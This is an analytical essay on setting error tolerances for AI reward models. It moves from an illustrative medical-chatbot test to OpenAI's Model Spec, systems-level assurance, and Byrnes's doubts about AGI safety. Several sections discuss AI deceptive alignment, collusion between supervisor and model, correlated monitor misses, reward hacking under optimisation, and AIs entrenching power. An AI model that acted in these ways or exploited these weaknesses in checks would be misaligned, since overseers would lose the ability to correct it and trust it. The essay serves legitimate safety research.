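The tolerance below is an illustration for a reward model used to choose among a chatbot's draft answers to medical questions. No company or regulator uses this tolerance, and all its figures are hypothetical.

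| Item | Requirement (illustration only) |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The share of prompts for which the reward model's top-scoring answer contains an error of a given severity. Two doctors independently grade each answer by its worst error, and a third settles disagreements. |
| Prompts | 30,000 typed questions in English from adults about their own symptoms, medicines or test results, drawn at random from the past three months of use. Images and long conversations are outside the limit. |
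| Optimisation pressure | Best-of-16 from one specified starting model. The company may not use the reward model for reinforcement learning. |
| Confidence | For each severity class, 95% confidence that the true error rate is below the limit. |
| Failure | The company does not use the reward model for medical questions. It looks for the cause, corrects it and repeats the test on new prompts. It publishes the result of every attempt. |

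The limits depend on the severity of the error:

| Severity | Example of an error | Limit (illustration only) | Most errors allowed in 30,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A wrong detail that would not change what the user does | 1 in 20 | 1,437 |
| Moderate | Advice that leaves a treatable rash untreated for another week | 1 in 100 | 271 |
| Serious | Approval of two medicines that together could put the user in hospital | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
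| Critical | Advice to wait until morning when the user describes a heart attack | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |

The doctors grade only the answer that the user would see, instead of measuring ranking accuracy, because mistakes at the top of the ranking matter most. If too many of these answers are dangerous, the doctors can also grade one randomly chosen draft from the 16 for each prompt. If the random drafts are just as bad, the starting model is probably at fault, but if they are better, the reward model is favouring dangerous answers.

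The limit on optimisation pressure matters because a reward model that works well on 16 drafts may fail on more. Best-of-n moves the system away from its starting model by a KL divergence of at most

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is about 1.8 for 16 drafts and 3.2 for 64. A company that wanted to draw 64 would have to repeat the test.

The number of errors allowed is lower than the limit alone suggests, because a bad reward model can pass by chance. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the doctors would find 30 serious errors on average, but 20 or fewer about 3.5% of the time. Even one critical error in 30,000 answers would leave too much doubt. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance of finding none in $n$ answers is $0.9999^n$, which falls below 5% only when $n$ reaches 29,956, so the test needs about 30,000 prompts.

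The company would have to do much better than the limit to be confident of passing. With a true critical error rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it would still fail 78% of the time. For a 90% chance of finding no critical errors, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 285,000. A company might be tempted to keep trying until it passed. A reward model exactly at the critical limit has a 5% chance of passing on critical errors in each attempt, and about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten, so the company has to publish every attempt.

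Grading is most of the work. At five minutes an answer, two doctors would need 5,000 hours between them, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. They will also overlook some errors. If they miss one critical error in five, finding none shows only that the true rate is below about 1 in 8,000.

If a service gives a million medical answers a day, even a limit of 1 in 10,000 would permit up to 100 critical errors daily. Some people would call that monstrous, while others would ask what the users would have done without the chatbot. Supporters of written tolerances can reply that a company with no limit also accepts some rate of dangerous answers, and may never have worked out what that rate is.

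### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec, which OpenAI has published in versions since 2024, is the closest existing document to the one Achiam pictured. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave each instruction a level of authority, so that a few firm rules override user requests and most other guidance is a default that users can change. It also named three kinds of risk: misaligned goals, execution errors (such as wrong medication doses) and harmful instructions. OpenAI suggested ways to reduce the impact of execution errors, such as expressing uncertainty, but did not give an acceptable error rate.

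*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* lists the Spec's contents as goals, public commitments, rules, aids for judging unclear cases and worked examples. Error rates are also missing from this list. OpenAI describes the Spec there as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do. The Spec therefore has the specific behaviours that Achiam wanted, but apparently not the tolerances.

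To measure how well its models follow its Model Spec, OpenAI tested six of them on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). GPT-5 Thinking, one of the six, graded every answer, including its own, five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and an answer counted as compliant if its median grade was at least 6. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the newest model tested, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 87%. Guo and Wolfe did not set a pass mark. They warned against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores are not weighted by importance or by how often each situation comes up. For example, writing three haiku at a user's request when the developer allows only one lowers a model's score as much as failing a prompt about a dangerous request.

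The test is also too small to support a tolerance for any one clause, since it has fewer than three prompts per clause on average. A model that passed three out of three prompts on a clause could still violate that clause as much as 63% of the time, at 95% confidence. Guo and Wolfe call the test a low-resolution view, and OpenAI uses more detailed safety evaluations to inform its release decisions.

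In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance and added advice on using context. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept firm limits where it considers them necessary to protect people. Neither article mentions an error rate among the changes.

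The change may be smaller than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in practice, with rules of action still at the centre. He regrets that OpenAI replaced "misaligned goals" and "execution errors" with a single category for failures that originate with the model. This matters for tolerances because anyone setting limits would need to tell the two kinds of failure apart. A company might accept a small rate of wrong doses caused by execution errors, but the same rate would be far more alarming if the model was pursuing some other goal.

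Relying on judgment makes it harder to count errors. Two graders can agree on whether a chatbot wrote one haiku or three, but they will agree less often on whether it acted with care. Guo and Wolfe found that even with the older Spec, grading was more accurate when each prompt came with a short note on what compliance meant, although in theory the Spec should have been enough. Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples in the new version have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases, where graders most need help.

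The need for judgment is a stronger objection to Achiam's hundreds of pages of specific behaviours than to his error tolerances. The doctors in the specimen can grade how dangerous an answer is without knowing which rule the chatbot followed. British nuclear regulators similarly let the operator choose its safety measures, then compare the resulting risk with a number. OpenAI could likewise let a model decide how to answer a question about chest pain while limiting how often the answer is dangerous. Setting a tolerance for departures from human intent would be much harder, because no profession can grade a million users' intentions as doctors can grade a dose.

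## The case for limits on the whole system

The example tolerance for medical questions covers only the chatbot's answer, not what happens afterwards. If the answer gives a wrong dose, a pharmacist might catch it, the user might read the packet, or the user might swallow the pills. Safety engineers such as Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby therefore think that a limit should apply to the whole system in its setting, including the people who use it. On this view, engineers can't set a reward model's acceptable error in isolation. They have to work it out from how much harm the whole system is allowed to do, and it changes when any other part of the system changes.

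American aviation regulators already treat software this way. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, the FAA certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. The software still has to meet general standards of quality. A minimum ranking accuracy could be such a standard for reward models. Meeting it would show that a model was competently built, but not that any particular product using it was safe.

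### Eight steps, and where they break down

For an autopilot, Bloomfield and Rushby's eight steps might look like this:

| Step | Example for an autopilot |
|---|---|
| 1. Environment | The aircraft, the weather, the crew, and the sensors and how often they fail |
| 2. System requirements | Hold the altitude within a set range |
| 3. Hazard analysis | The nose might pitch down without a command |
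| 4. Safety requirements | A maximum failure rate, and no catastrophe from any single fault |
| 5. Requirements validation | Confirm that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, including any that the safety measures create |
| 6. System specification | How the autopilot turns sensor readings into movements of the controls |
| 7. Implementation and verification | Build it, then use code reviews, analysis and tests to show that it meets the requirements |
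| 8. Assurance case | Argue from all this evidence that the aircraft may fly |

The process breaks down in two places for AI. Steps 6 and 7 are difficult for any system that relies on machine learning, because nobody knows in enough detail how a learned model works. Developers fall back on random testing and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke failures. Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods give very little confidence. Steps 1 to 5 are difficult for a general-purpose model in particular, because its developer doesn't know where other people will use it.

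Bloomfield and Rushby trace modern aircraft accidents to requirements and not to verification, which suggests that the early steps deserve more attention than they get. A company that keeps improving its measurements of a reward model but never asks what harm its product could do is neglecting the part of the process that has caused the accidents. Aviation's verification methods are slow and expensive, but they are quite elementary and engineers know how to carry them out. The accident record is therefore less reassuring about verification in AI, because aviation has had no accidents from step 7 only through its engineers' mastery of that step, which AI developers lack.

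### Safe use of AI or safe AI

Traditional assurance requires near-complete understanding of every critical component. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider such understanding infeasible for AI. They propose making the AI less critical by guarding it with simpler systems, some of which engineers can assure by conventional means.

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) distinguish "safe use of AI" from "safe AI" and urge developers to pursue the former. A self-driving car may use AI only to recognise objects, within an otherwise conventionally engineered system. In a logistics system built for one purpose, engineers can still identify and quantify the possible harms and derive how dependable the system must be. Many newer products, however, are little more than a wrapper around a language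 model, and their builders tend to rely for safety on training the model to behave well. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this training to remain imperfect because a language model has huge numbers of individually rare defects. They call aligning opaque AI systems an intractable problem.

That is a strong claim for a two-page position paper, and they offer little evidence for it beyond the opacity of the models. They also acknowledge a difficulty with their alternative. A conventional program can check some outputs of an AI system, but if a task needs AI, checking it will probably need AI as well. They want such checkers to be different from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable. For a chatbot that answers medical questions, somebody would have to build a learned model that could be trusted to judge medical answers, which is much of the original problem of making the AI safe.

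### Deriving a limit from the top down

Suppose a company decides that its system may cause serious harm at most once in a million tasks. A separate check reviews the trained model's output before anyone acts on it. If the model fails in a share $p$ of tasks, and the check misses a share $m$ of those failures, harm occurs in a share $p \times m$ of tasks. The model's allowance is therefore

$$p \le \frac{1/1{,}000{,}000}{m}$$

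If a check independent of the model misses 1% of failures, $m$ is 0.01 and the trained model may fail up to once in 10,000 tasks. Without a check, the limit would be one failure in a million tasks.

Now suppose the failures come from errors in the reward model and the check misses half of them. The allowance falls to 2 in a million, 50 times stricter, although the company has not changed its limit on harm. The check could easily miss that many if the company fitted both it and the reward model to ratings from the same people. If those people were too impressed by confident answers, the reward model would give a confident wrong dose a high score. Training would make such answers more common, and the check would approve them.

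A real model would fail for a mixture of reasons. Say that one failure in ten comes from the reward model, and that the check misses half of these and 1% of the rest. Overall it misses

$$0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.059$$

or 5.9% of failures. A company that had tried out its check only on the other failures would put the figure at 1% and let the model fail once in 10,000 tasks. It would then cause almost six serious harms per million tasks instead of one, and about five of the six would come from the reward model. To stay within the limit, the model could fail only once in 59,000 tasks.

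These allowances apply to the trained model, so to test a reward model against one, the company would have to train a model with that reward model and measure how often the trained model failed. The company can also use the derivation to decide which failures to look for. It should spend more effort on failures that its check is likely to miss, even if they are a small minority.

Adding more checks helps less if a common cause might disable them all at once. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling high-impact generative AI, includes a bound showing that the developer then can't certify that the checks jointly miss less than the probability of that cause, however many checks there are. If three checks each missed 1% of failures independently, they would together miss one in a million, and by the formula above the model could fail at every task without breaking the limit. Nobody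 should believe this, because the checks may share a weakness. If one failure in 1,000 has a cause that disables all three, the model may fail at most once in 1,000 tasks, and a fourth check with the same weakness would not raise that allowed rate.

### When safeguards fail together

Engineers learned long before language models not to assume that failures are independent. *Mitigating potential deviations*, guidance for makers of automated vehicles by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, reviews studies in which separate teams wrote software for the same job. Using several versions helped, but usually much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. One explanation is that some cases are hard, so programmers working separately make similar mistakes on them. The guidance also cites the North American blackout of 2003, when backup systems failed in the same way as the primary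 systems.

AI models have more in common than programmers do, since they often share training data or a base model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, and much more so when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. More accurate models may therefore catch fewer of one another's mistakes than their accuracy suggests. Using a different type of judge doesn't necessarily help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. Some of that overlap could come from disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct answers.

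Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the effect of such overlap using 560 actions by AI agents that a safeguard ought to block. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%. Each judge therefore missed about half of the bad actions that the other had missed, the same share as in the hypothetical check above. A rule-based check and one AI judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

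Yang compared checks with each other, not with the model they supervise, and nobody in the experiment was trying to get past them. Some actions may also be hard for any AI judge to assess. Yang estimates that this difficulty accounts for between 32% and 62% of the overlap, depending on how one measures it. The cause hardly matters to someone setting an allowance, because the formula uses the joint miss rate. Yang also found that a check's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to its value. One set of extra rules cut the rule-based check's misses by 20%, but the combined system did not improve because the AI judges had already caught nearly everything the rules added.

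Combining training methods also gives less protection when their failures are correlated. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) considers ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in 10 billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of the techniques add no protection.

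To see which case is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai compared seven real techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. RLHF, training on feedback from another AI, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor turned out to have five of these weaknesses in common:

- AI capabilities advance very far or very suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned.
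- Narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes the model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training turns into dangerous behaviour elsewhere.

The two techniques that use an AI supervisor are also vulnerable to collusion between the supervisor and the model. These three techniques are the cheap ones that fit easily into current training methods, so a company in a hurry is likely to combine them, even though they fail together. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, with methods that read and alter a model's internal activity. In their table, these two share only the last weakness on the list.

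Dung and Mai rightly call the analysis exploratory. They reached their verdicts by argument, not experiment, and their table doesn't show how often a shared weakness would cause a failure. Their text is also inconsistent with their table on whether one of the seven techniques is vulnerable to deception. An engineer could use the table to decide which combinations to test, but could not derive a value of $m$ from it.

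Measuring $m$ is hard because a shared error leaves few traces. Developers often treat disagreement between judges as a warning sign, but Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates long answers by 0.3 points, their scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were 0.3 points better and the judges were all correct. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) similarly finds that shared errors leave no contradiction to detect if they are internally consistent.

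Averaging doesn't remove a shared error either. If $J$ judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, Afrin and Shihab show that their average is only as good as that of

$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a practical case, in which researchers trained a small language model against the average verdict of four models from different families. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but training ended in the same collapse from reward hacking.

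The company therefore needs an outside standard, such as an answer key or a record of what happened to patients. That standard will have errors too, and Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in it look exactly like an error shared by all the judges. They suggest using two standards that work in different ways, for example an exact verifier and a separate judge, so that their errors are unlikely to match.

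### Systems without a fixed setting

These calculations start from a limit of one serious harm in a million tasks. Someone who builds a service for pharmacists can choose such a limit because they know what the tasks are and what could go wrong. A company that trains a general-purpose model doesn't know this. The same model may write a birthday poem in one product and advise on insulin in another, and no single limit on harm makes sense for both. If a reward model's allowance for error has to be based on the setting where the system is used, it seems that no allowance can be set for a general-purpose system's reward model.

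Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this is a serious difficulty. Part of their reply is to take representative applications through all eight steps. For instance, a developer might find that its model can be allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 tasks as a homework helper, once in 10,000 when issuing refunds, and once in a million when answering questions about medicines. The developer could then train the model to meet the strictest figure, or tell customers not to use it for medicines without a better check. Bloomfield and Rushby also want model developers to share their safety evidence and make it easy for customers to add outside checks, since the customers have to do the rest of the derivation.

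Supporters of whole-system limits would also analyse worst cases, provided that developers justify which ones they choose. Nuclear engineers design a plant for the largest tsunami they consider credible, so that they don't have to analyse every smaller wave. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that the safety commitments made around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul focus on catastrophic misuse without explaining how anyone selected those scenarios. Such a list can also leave out ordinary harms that become intolerable at scale.

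The reply works better for representative applications than for worst cases, because a chatbot, unlike a wing or a sea wall, can pass the hardest test and still fail an easier one. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that listing enough events to cover AI applications adequately may be difficult. This is hardest for general-purpose agents that can do almost anything a person does at a computer. The 2025 paper acknowledges that, for many of these agents' tasks, people can recognise good work but can't easily specify it in advance or check it.

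Bloomfield and Rushby are least helpful on AI that might take control from people. In 2025 they considered this threat remote because they thought the technology was a long way from real intelligence. AI has advanced too fast since then for a safety argument to rest on that judgement. They also expected any defence against such a system to come from outside it, as "coordinated destructive resistance". No company can test such resistance to find out what share of failures it would miss.

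## The case that no tolerance can yet be trusted

For Steven Byrnes, the main problem is the danger of AI taking control from people, which Bloomfield and Rushby set aside because they considered it remote. He assumes that companies will eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever a very capable person can do, and asks whether engineers' usual methods could make it safe. From 2015 to 2021 he was a physicist at a firm whose engineers built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor package for a spacecraft that flies through the sun's corona. He worked on early-stage design, so he doesn't call himself an expert on high-reliability engineering. But he saw how much his colleagues had to know before they could trust a tolerance, and he thinks nobody knows anything comparable about AGI.

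### What the engineers knew

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes describes engineers who knew exactly what their device should do and which temperatures, vibrations and attacks it had to withstand. They also understood how it worked well enough to calculate its overall performance from the tolerances of its parts.

They used tests to check that understanding. Suppose an engineer calculates that a bracket will bend 2 mm under a test load, and the limit is 5 mm. If the bracket bends 3.5 mm, it passes, but a careful engineer would stop to find out why the calculation was wrong, because the same mistake could matter more in flight. A company that measures a ranking accuracy of 90% can tell that it beat its minimum of 85%. But usually nobody has calculated beforehand what the figure should be, so the test can't reveal a misunderstanding in the same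 way.

Good calculations can sometimes make up for a test that nobody can run. The engineers could not test their sensor package in the corona beforehand, but it worked there the first time.

### A job that nobody can specify

A specification for a sensor might require a reading every 10 milliseconds, with limits on noise and drift. Byrnes asks what the equivalent would be for an AI whose owner wants it to make $250 billion by founding and running a company, as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody could have told Bezos how to run a modern cloud-computing business when he started Amazon in 1994, because the idea didn't exist. A specification detailed enough to check his decisions would have had to contain his inventions. Byrnes thinks such an AI would be so valuable precisely because nobody can write down what it should do.

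Even if nobody can specify an AI's work, people may still be able to limit its errors. Amazon's investors couldn't specify Bezos's work, but they could read audited accounts, and a court could have punished him for fraud. These limits work on a person who needs other people's cooperation. Byrnes imagines millions of AIs that make decisions too fast for people to check and could eventually run the world without human help. His conclusion therefore depends as much on how powerful the AIs are as on how hard it is to specify their work.

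### Testing in the wrong conditions

Byrnes argues that no safe test can give AIs a real opportunity to entrench their power irreversibly, so they must already behave well the first time they have one. Without this limit, developers might not need to understand an AI if they could test it as often as they liked, with little at stake, in exactly the conditions where it would be used, and fix each failure as it appeared.

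He doesn't think gradual progress solves this. If physicists feared that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, they could not rule it out by testing bombs a tenth and then a fifth of the size. Physicists on the Manhattan Project dealt with that fear by calculation, and AI developers have no equivalent. The comparison assumes that smaller tests give no warning. Weaker AIs might misbehave in small ways first, which would warn developers, but they might instead behave well only because they couldn't yet get away with misbehaving.

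Byrnes also separates *reliability*, which is doing a specific thing in a specific situation, from *robustness*, which is continuing to work when the situation changes. A car might be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and 10% reliable at high speed in cold rain. He thinks language models are much less robust than reliable, since users could still trick all of them into breaking their rules after years of work to prevent it.

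Even a few unfamiliar situations can make a tested figure misleading. Suppose an AI fails once in 10,000 tasks of the kind its developers tested, but half the time in unfamiliar situations, which make up 1% of its work. Its overall failure rate is

$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.5 \approx 0.0051$$

or about 51 times the rate in the tests. Making it a hundred times more reliable on the tested tasks would barely change this, because nearly all the failures come from the other 1%.

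John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, made a similar argument about a bridge. In his example, an engineer is responsible for the safety of a bridge far larger than any built before. An assistant that has studied millions of existing bridges reports that a scaled-up version of a standard design will probably stand. Wentworth would not build it without simulations, because the record covers only smaller bridges. He argues that evidence too weak to justify building a completely novel bridge is also too weak for AI.

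Bridge engineers' models have sometimes been wrong too. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened, because its designers hadn't understood what wind could do to such a slender deck. The collapse is a reason to compare detailed measurements with the model, as Byrnes recommends, and it makes extrapolating from past successes look even worse.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that predicting whether AI will turn out well is a different task from proving it safe. He is right, and both tasks are useful. Someone deciding which research to fund may need only the prediction, but a company that relies on a tolerance needs grounds for believing the limit will hold. Wentworth later clarified that these grounds need not be a guarantee, as long as they cover the rare cases where he expects most of the danger.

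### Byrnes's concession

Byrnes agrees with Achiam that AI developers need the practices of other engineers, which he calls "the bare minimum" for getting a system to work the first time in a very new situation. He considers the task hopeless without them and still very difficult with them. But he thinks nobody yet knows how to apply them to AGI, and he doubts that AI companies have the culture, the time or even the desire to do so.

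Byrnes suspects that a useful specification would describe an AI's motivation instead of its actions. He develops this idea in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), where he looks for a reward function that could give a brain-like AI some of the better human motives. He fears that an AI rewarded only for other people's pleasure might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. A reward based on human approval might add honesty and pride in good conduct, but he worries that these would collapse once the AI was too powerful for anyone to catch it misbehaving. The AI could also be wrong about whose feelings count. It may be indifferent to people if it includes too few beings, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if it includes too many. Byrnes calls the underlying problem unsolved and has no figure for how much of any of these errors would be safe.

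### How close a copy of human values must be

The dispute about how much error such a motivation can contain is much older. *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) argued that a future not shaped by goals closely inherited from human morals would contain almost nothing of worth. Yudkowsky imagined a mind with nearly all human values but no dislike of repetition, which would replay one excellent experience until the end of time. Another mind might want to feel that it had helped a friend without caring whether it had helped anyone.

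His claim about small errors is more limited than the title suggests. He wrote that "not every single blow will shatter all value", but that more than one possible blow would. His examples also leave out a whole component of human value rather than getting every component slightly wrong. If he is right, a limit on overall error is useless, because a copy that is 99% right could still lack a critical component. Developers would need a separate limit for each critical component and a complete list of those components, which nobody has.

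Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, questioned this in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019). She expected a learned copy of human values to contain milder errors than a written description. Someone describing a face in words might forget the nostrils, but a machine-learning system's imperfect picture of a face usually still looks like a face. She also noted that the argument depends on an AI taking over suddenly and keeping its values forever. If AI gains influence gradually, people can keep correcting it, and the outcome depends on whether they correct it faster than its influence grows. Grace left open whether small errors are harmless, because she considered their size and effects empirical questions that hardly anyone had analysed.

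Wentworth replied that nobody knows how to measure whether an error is small. Two ideas that seem similar to a person may be far apart in a neural network's representation, and vice versa. Shah answered that machine learning is good at learning which things are similar, as it has done with images. But even he thought things were reasonably likely to go badly if developers froze an AI's learned values and then made it much more capable. He expected AI to keep learning, and preferred an AI that tries to help people, as a personal assistant does, over one that guesses their values and pursues them on its own.

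Another commenter proposed testing a network by finding the image it rates as most cat-like and checking whether that image looks like a cat. Research on image networks suggests that it generally won't, because a search without extra constraints produces noise that the network responds to strongly. A network can therefore be accurate on ordinary photographs and still give its highest cat rating to an image that looks nothing like a cat.

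Wentworth later sketched how to describe the sensitivity to errors. Start from the best possible world and change its features by small amounts $d_i$. The loss of value is roughly

$$\text{loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i k_i d_i^2$$

where $k_i$ is large for features that people care about a lot. A change of 0.1 costs 0.01 if $k$ is 2, but costs 1 if $k$ is 200. Nobody knows how to get these numbers for human values, and Wentworth admitted that his sketch had many other problems. It also leaves out what the AI does with its values. The same error might do little harm in an AI that asks permission and a great deal in one that pursues its goal as hard as it can.

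In a related reply to Grace, Byrnes argued that an AI that respected people's wish to stay in control would ask before doing anything drastic and irreversible, so people could correct its other mistakes. Researchers call this willingness to accept correction *corrigibility*. But another commenter warned that Grace's reassurance fails if an AI only pretends to share its developers' goals. Training would then no longer pull the AI's real goals towards the intended ones, so its real goals could be completely different instead of slightly wrong.

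In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts much of Yudkowsky's argument, but only for an AI that pursues its own long-term goals extremely hard and accepts no correction. He wants developers to build AI that follows instructions safely, which he thinks leaves far more room for error. An AI with strange motives need only follow its instructions in the dangerous situations it actually meets, or fail in a way that isn't catastrophic. Image classifiers similarly make mistakes no person would, yet many are reliable enough to use.

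Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, does not claim that developers can already measure this extra room. An AI meant to make money legally needs an aversion to breaking the law that is strong enough to outweigh the temptation, but not so strong that the AI refuses to do anything useful. He also admits that strange motives make behaviour in new situations harder to predict, and that developers must first rule out pretence by the AI. His optimism rests partly on how well today's models behave in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes finds that record less reassuring because he expects AGI to be a different kind of AI that keeps learning as people do.

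### Forbidden outcomes

Byrnes argues that specifying what an AI must not do is not enough, because nobody knows how to make an AI reliably obey "don't break the law." The law could tell Bezos what was forbidden even though nobody could have told him how to build Amazon, but a clever AI that obeys only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes however long the list is. If the AI obeys the spirit, Byrnes sees no need for 300 pages of prohibitions, because "Don't do bad things" would be enough.

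The second half of this answer is too quick. Well-meaning people still disagree about what is bad, and a long document can settle some of those disagreements, as OpenAI's staff found with the Model Spec. But no document can make an AI care about the spirit of the rules, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to do that.

One commenter on his essay suggests limiting physical resources instead. Engineers can build a switch, unconnected to any network, that cuts the power to a data centre, and they don't need to understand the AI to estimate how often the switch will fail. However, a switch that works 99.99% of the time gives poor protection if people recognise the danger soon enough in only half of cases. It also works only while the AI is confined to that data centre, and Byrnes is worried about AIs that have spread around the world.

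### Many AIs watching one another

The commenter who compared the problem to building reliable systems from unreliable components thinks Byrnes is wrong to focus on a single AI, because a data centre would run many and the well-behaved majority could restrain the rest. Carlsmith likewise expects that if a few copies go wrong on strange inputs, developers can use the others to help.

The commenter treats 99.9% of AIs being safe as equivalent to all AIs being safe 99.9% of the time. With 10,000 AIs, the first case means that 10 misbehave and 9,990 can watch them. In the second, if the AIs fail independently, about 10 misbehave at any moment and the others can still help. But if all 10,000 are copies of one model, they might all behave well for 999 days and all misbehave on the thousandth. The average is still 99.9%, but on that day no safe AI is left to watch the others. Byrnes also expects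 advanced AIs to be able to communicate and coordinate, which would make even separate failures less independent.

### Present systems

Byrnes's argument applies only partly to a chatbot that answers medical questions. Doctors can recognise a dangerous answer, and the company can limit the chatbot to the kinds of question it was tested on and test it again when the questions change. Testing can therefore largely make up for the fact that nobody understands the model well enough to calculate its error rate. A wrong answer may kill someone, but the company can still withdraw the chatbot and correct it. People who try to trick the chatbot are a harder case, because they look for situations that the tests missed.

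The argument becomes much stronger once an AI does work that people can't check, or can make changes they can't undo. This could happen without a new model. If the company gives its chatbot access to a pharmacy's ordering system and a week's work to do, the chatbot could take thousands of actions that no doctor reads. Meeting a limit on 30,000 graded answers would be very little evidence that it orders drugs safely.

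## Whether a small reward error stays small under optimisation

The specimen tolerance for medical questions allowed no optimisation stronger than best-of-16, because a reward model that is safe with 16 drafts may be dangerous with more. The three views first differ on how quickly that danger grows. The case for written tolerances depends on small errors in a reward model having small, or at least predictable, effects. Bloomfield and Rushby's method requires a way to infer failures of the trained system from an error in the score. Byrnes's position is easier to defend if a tiny error can ruin the result.

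### One bad output in a hundred

Suppose a chatbot's reward model scores every output between 0 and 1, and the score is exactly right for 99% of outputs. The other 1% contain a made-up claim stated confidently. Their true reward is 0, but the reward model gives them a 1. Suppose also that the true rewards of the correctly scored outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

This reward model is excellent by the usual measure, ranking accuracy. Two outputs drawn at random are both good 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99), and the model then ranks them correctly, so its accuracy is about 98%.

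Best-of-n picks a bad output whenever at least one of the n drafts is bad, since nothing can outscore it. The probability of this is $1 - 0.99^n$:

| Drafts (n) | Chance of picking a bad output | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
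| 256 | 92% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The reward model and its ranking accuracy are the same in every row. Selection helps a lot up to about ten drafts. At 64 drafts the company generates 63 extra answers for almost no benefit, and at 256 it would do far better to show users the first draft. The proxy reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would see steady improvement.

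A second reward model gets every score wrong by 0.02, too high or too low at random. Its ranking accuracy is also about 98%, and its average error is 0.02, twice as large as in the first case. Yet its regret cannot exceed 0.04, however many drafts the company draws, because the winner's score is at most 0.02 too high and the best draft's score is at most 0.02 too low. The company therefore cannot use ranking accuracy or average error to tell the harmless reward model from the dangerous one.

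### A bound on regret

A company that knows only the average error can still work out how bad things could get. Write $r(y)$ for the true reward of output $y$, $\hat r(y)$ for its proxy reward, and $\pi_0$ for the starting distribution, which gives the probability of each output before any optimisation. The average error is

$$e = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left|\hat r(y) - r(y)\right|$$

Suppose the average error is $e$ before optimisation, and optimisation makes no output more than $C$ times as probable as it was. Each output's error then counts at most $C$ times as much in the average as before, so the average error after optimisation is at most $Ce$.

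Regret compares two systems under the same cap. One, $\hat\pi$, gets as much proxy reward as possible, and the other, $\pi^*$, gets as much true reward as possible. The difference in their true rewards splits into three parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r-\hat r]}_{\le\, Ce} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r]}_{\le\, 0} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r]}_{\le\, Ce} \;\le\; 2Ce$$

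The middle part cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest proxy reward that the cap allows. The outer parts are average errors after optimisation, so neither exceeds $Ce$.

For best-of-n, $C$ is simply n. The method can choose an output only if it appears among the drafts, and n drafts are at most n times as likely to include it as one draft is. If the company wants regret of at most 0.05 with 64 drafts, it needs

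$$e \le \frac{0.05}{2\times 64} \approx 0.0004$$

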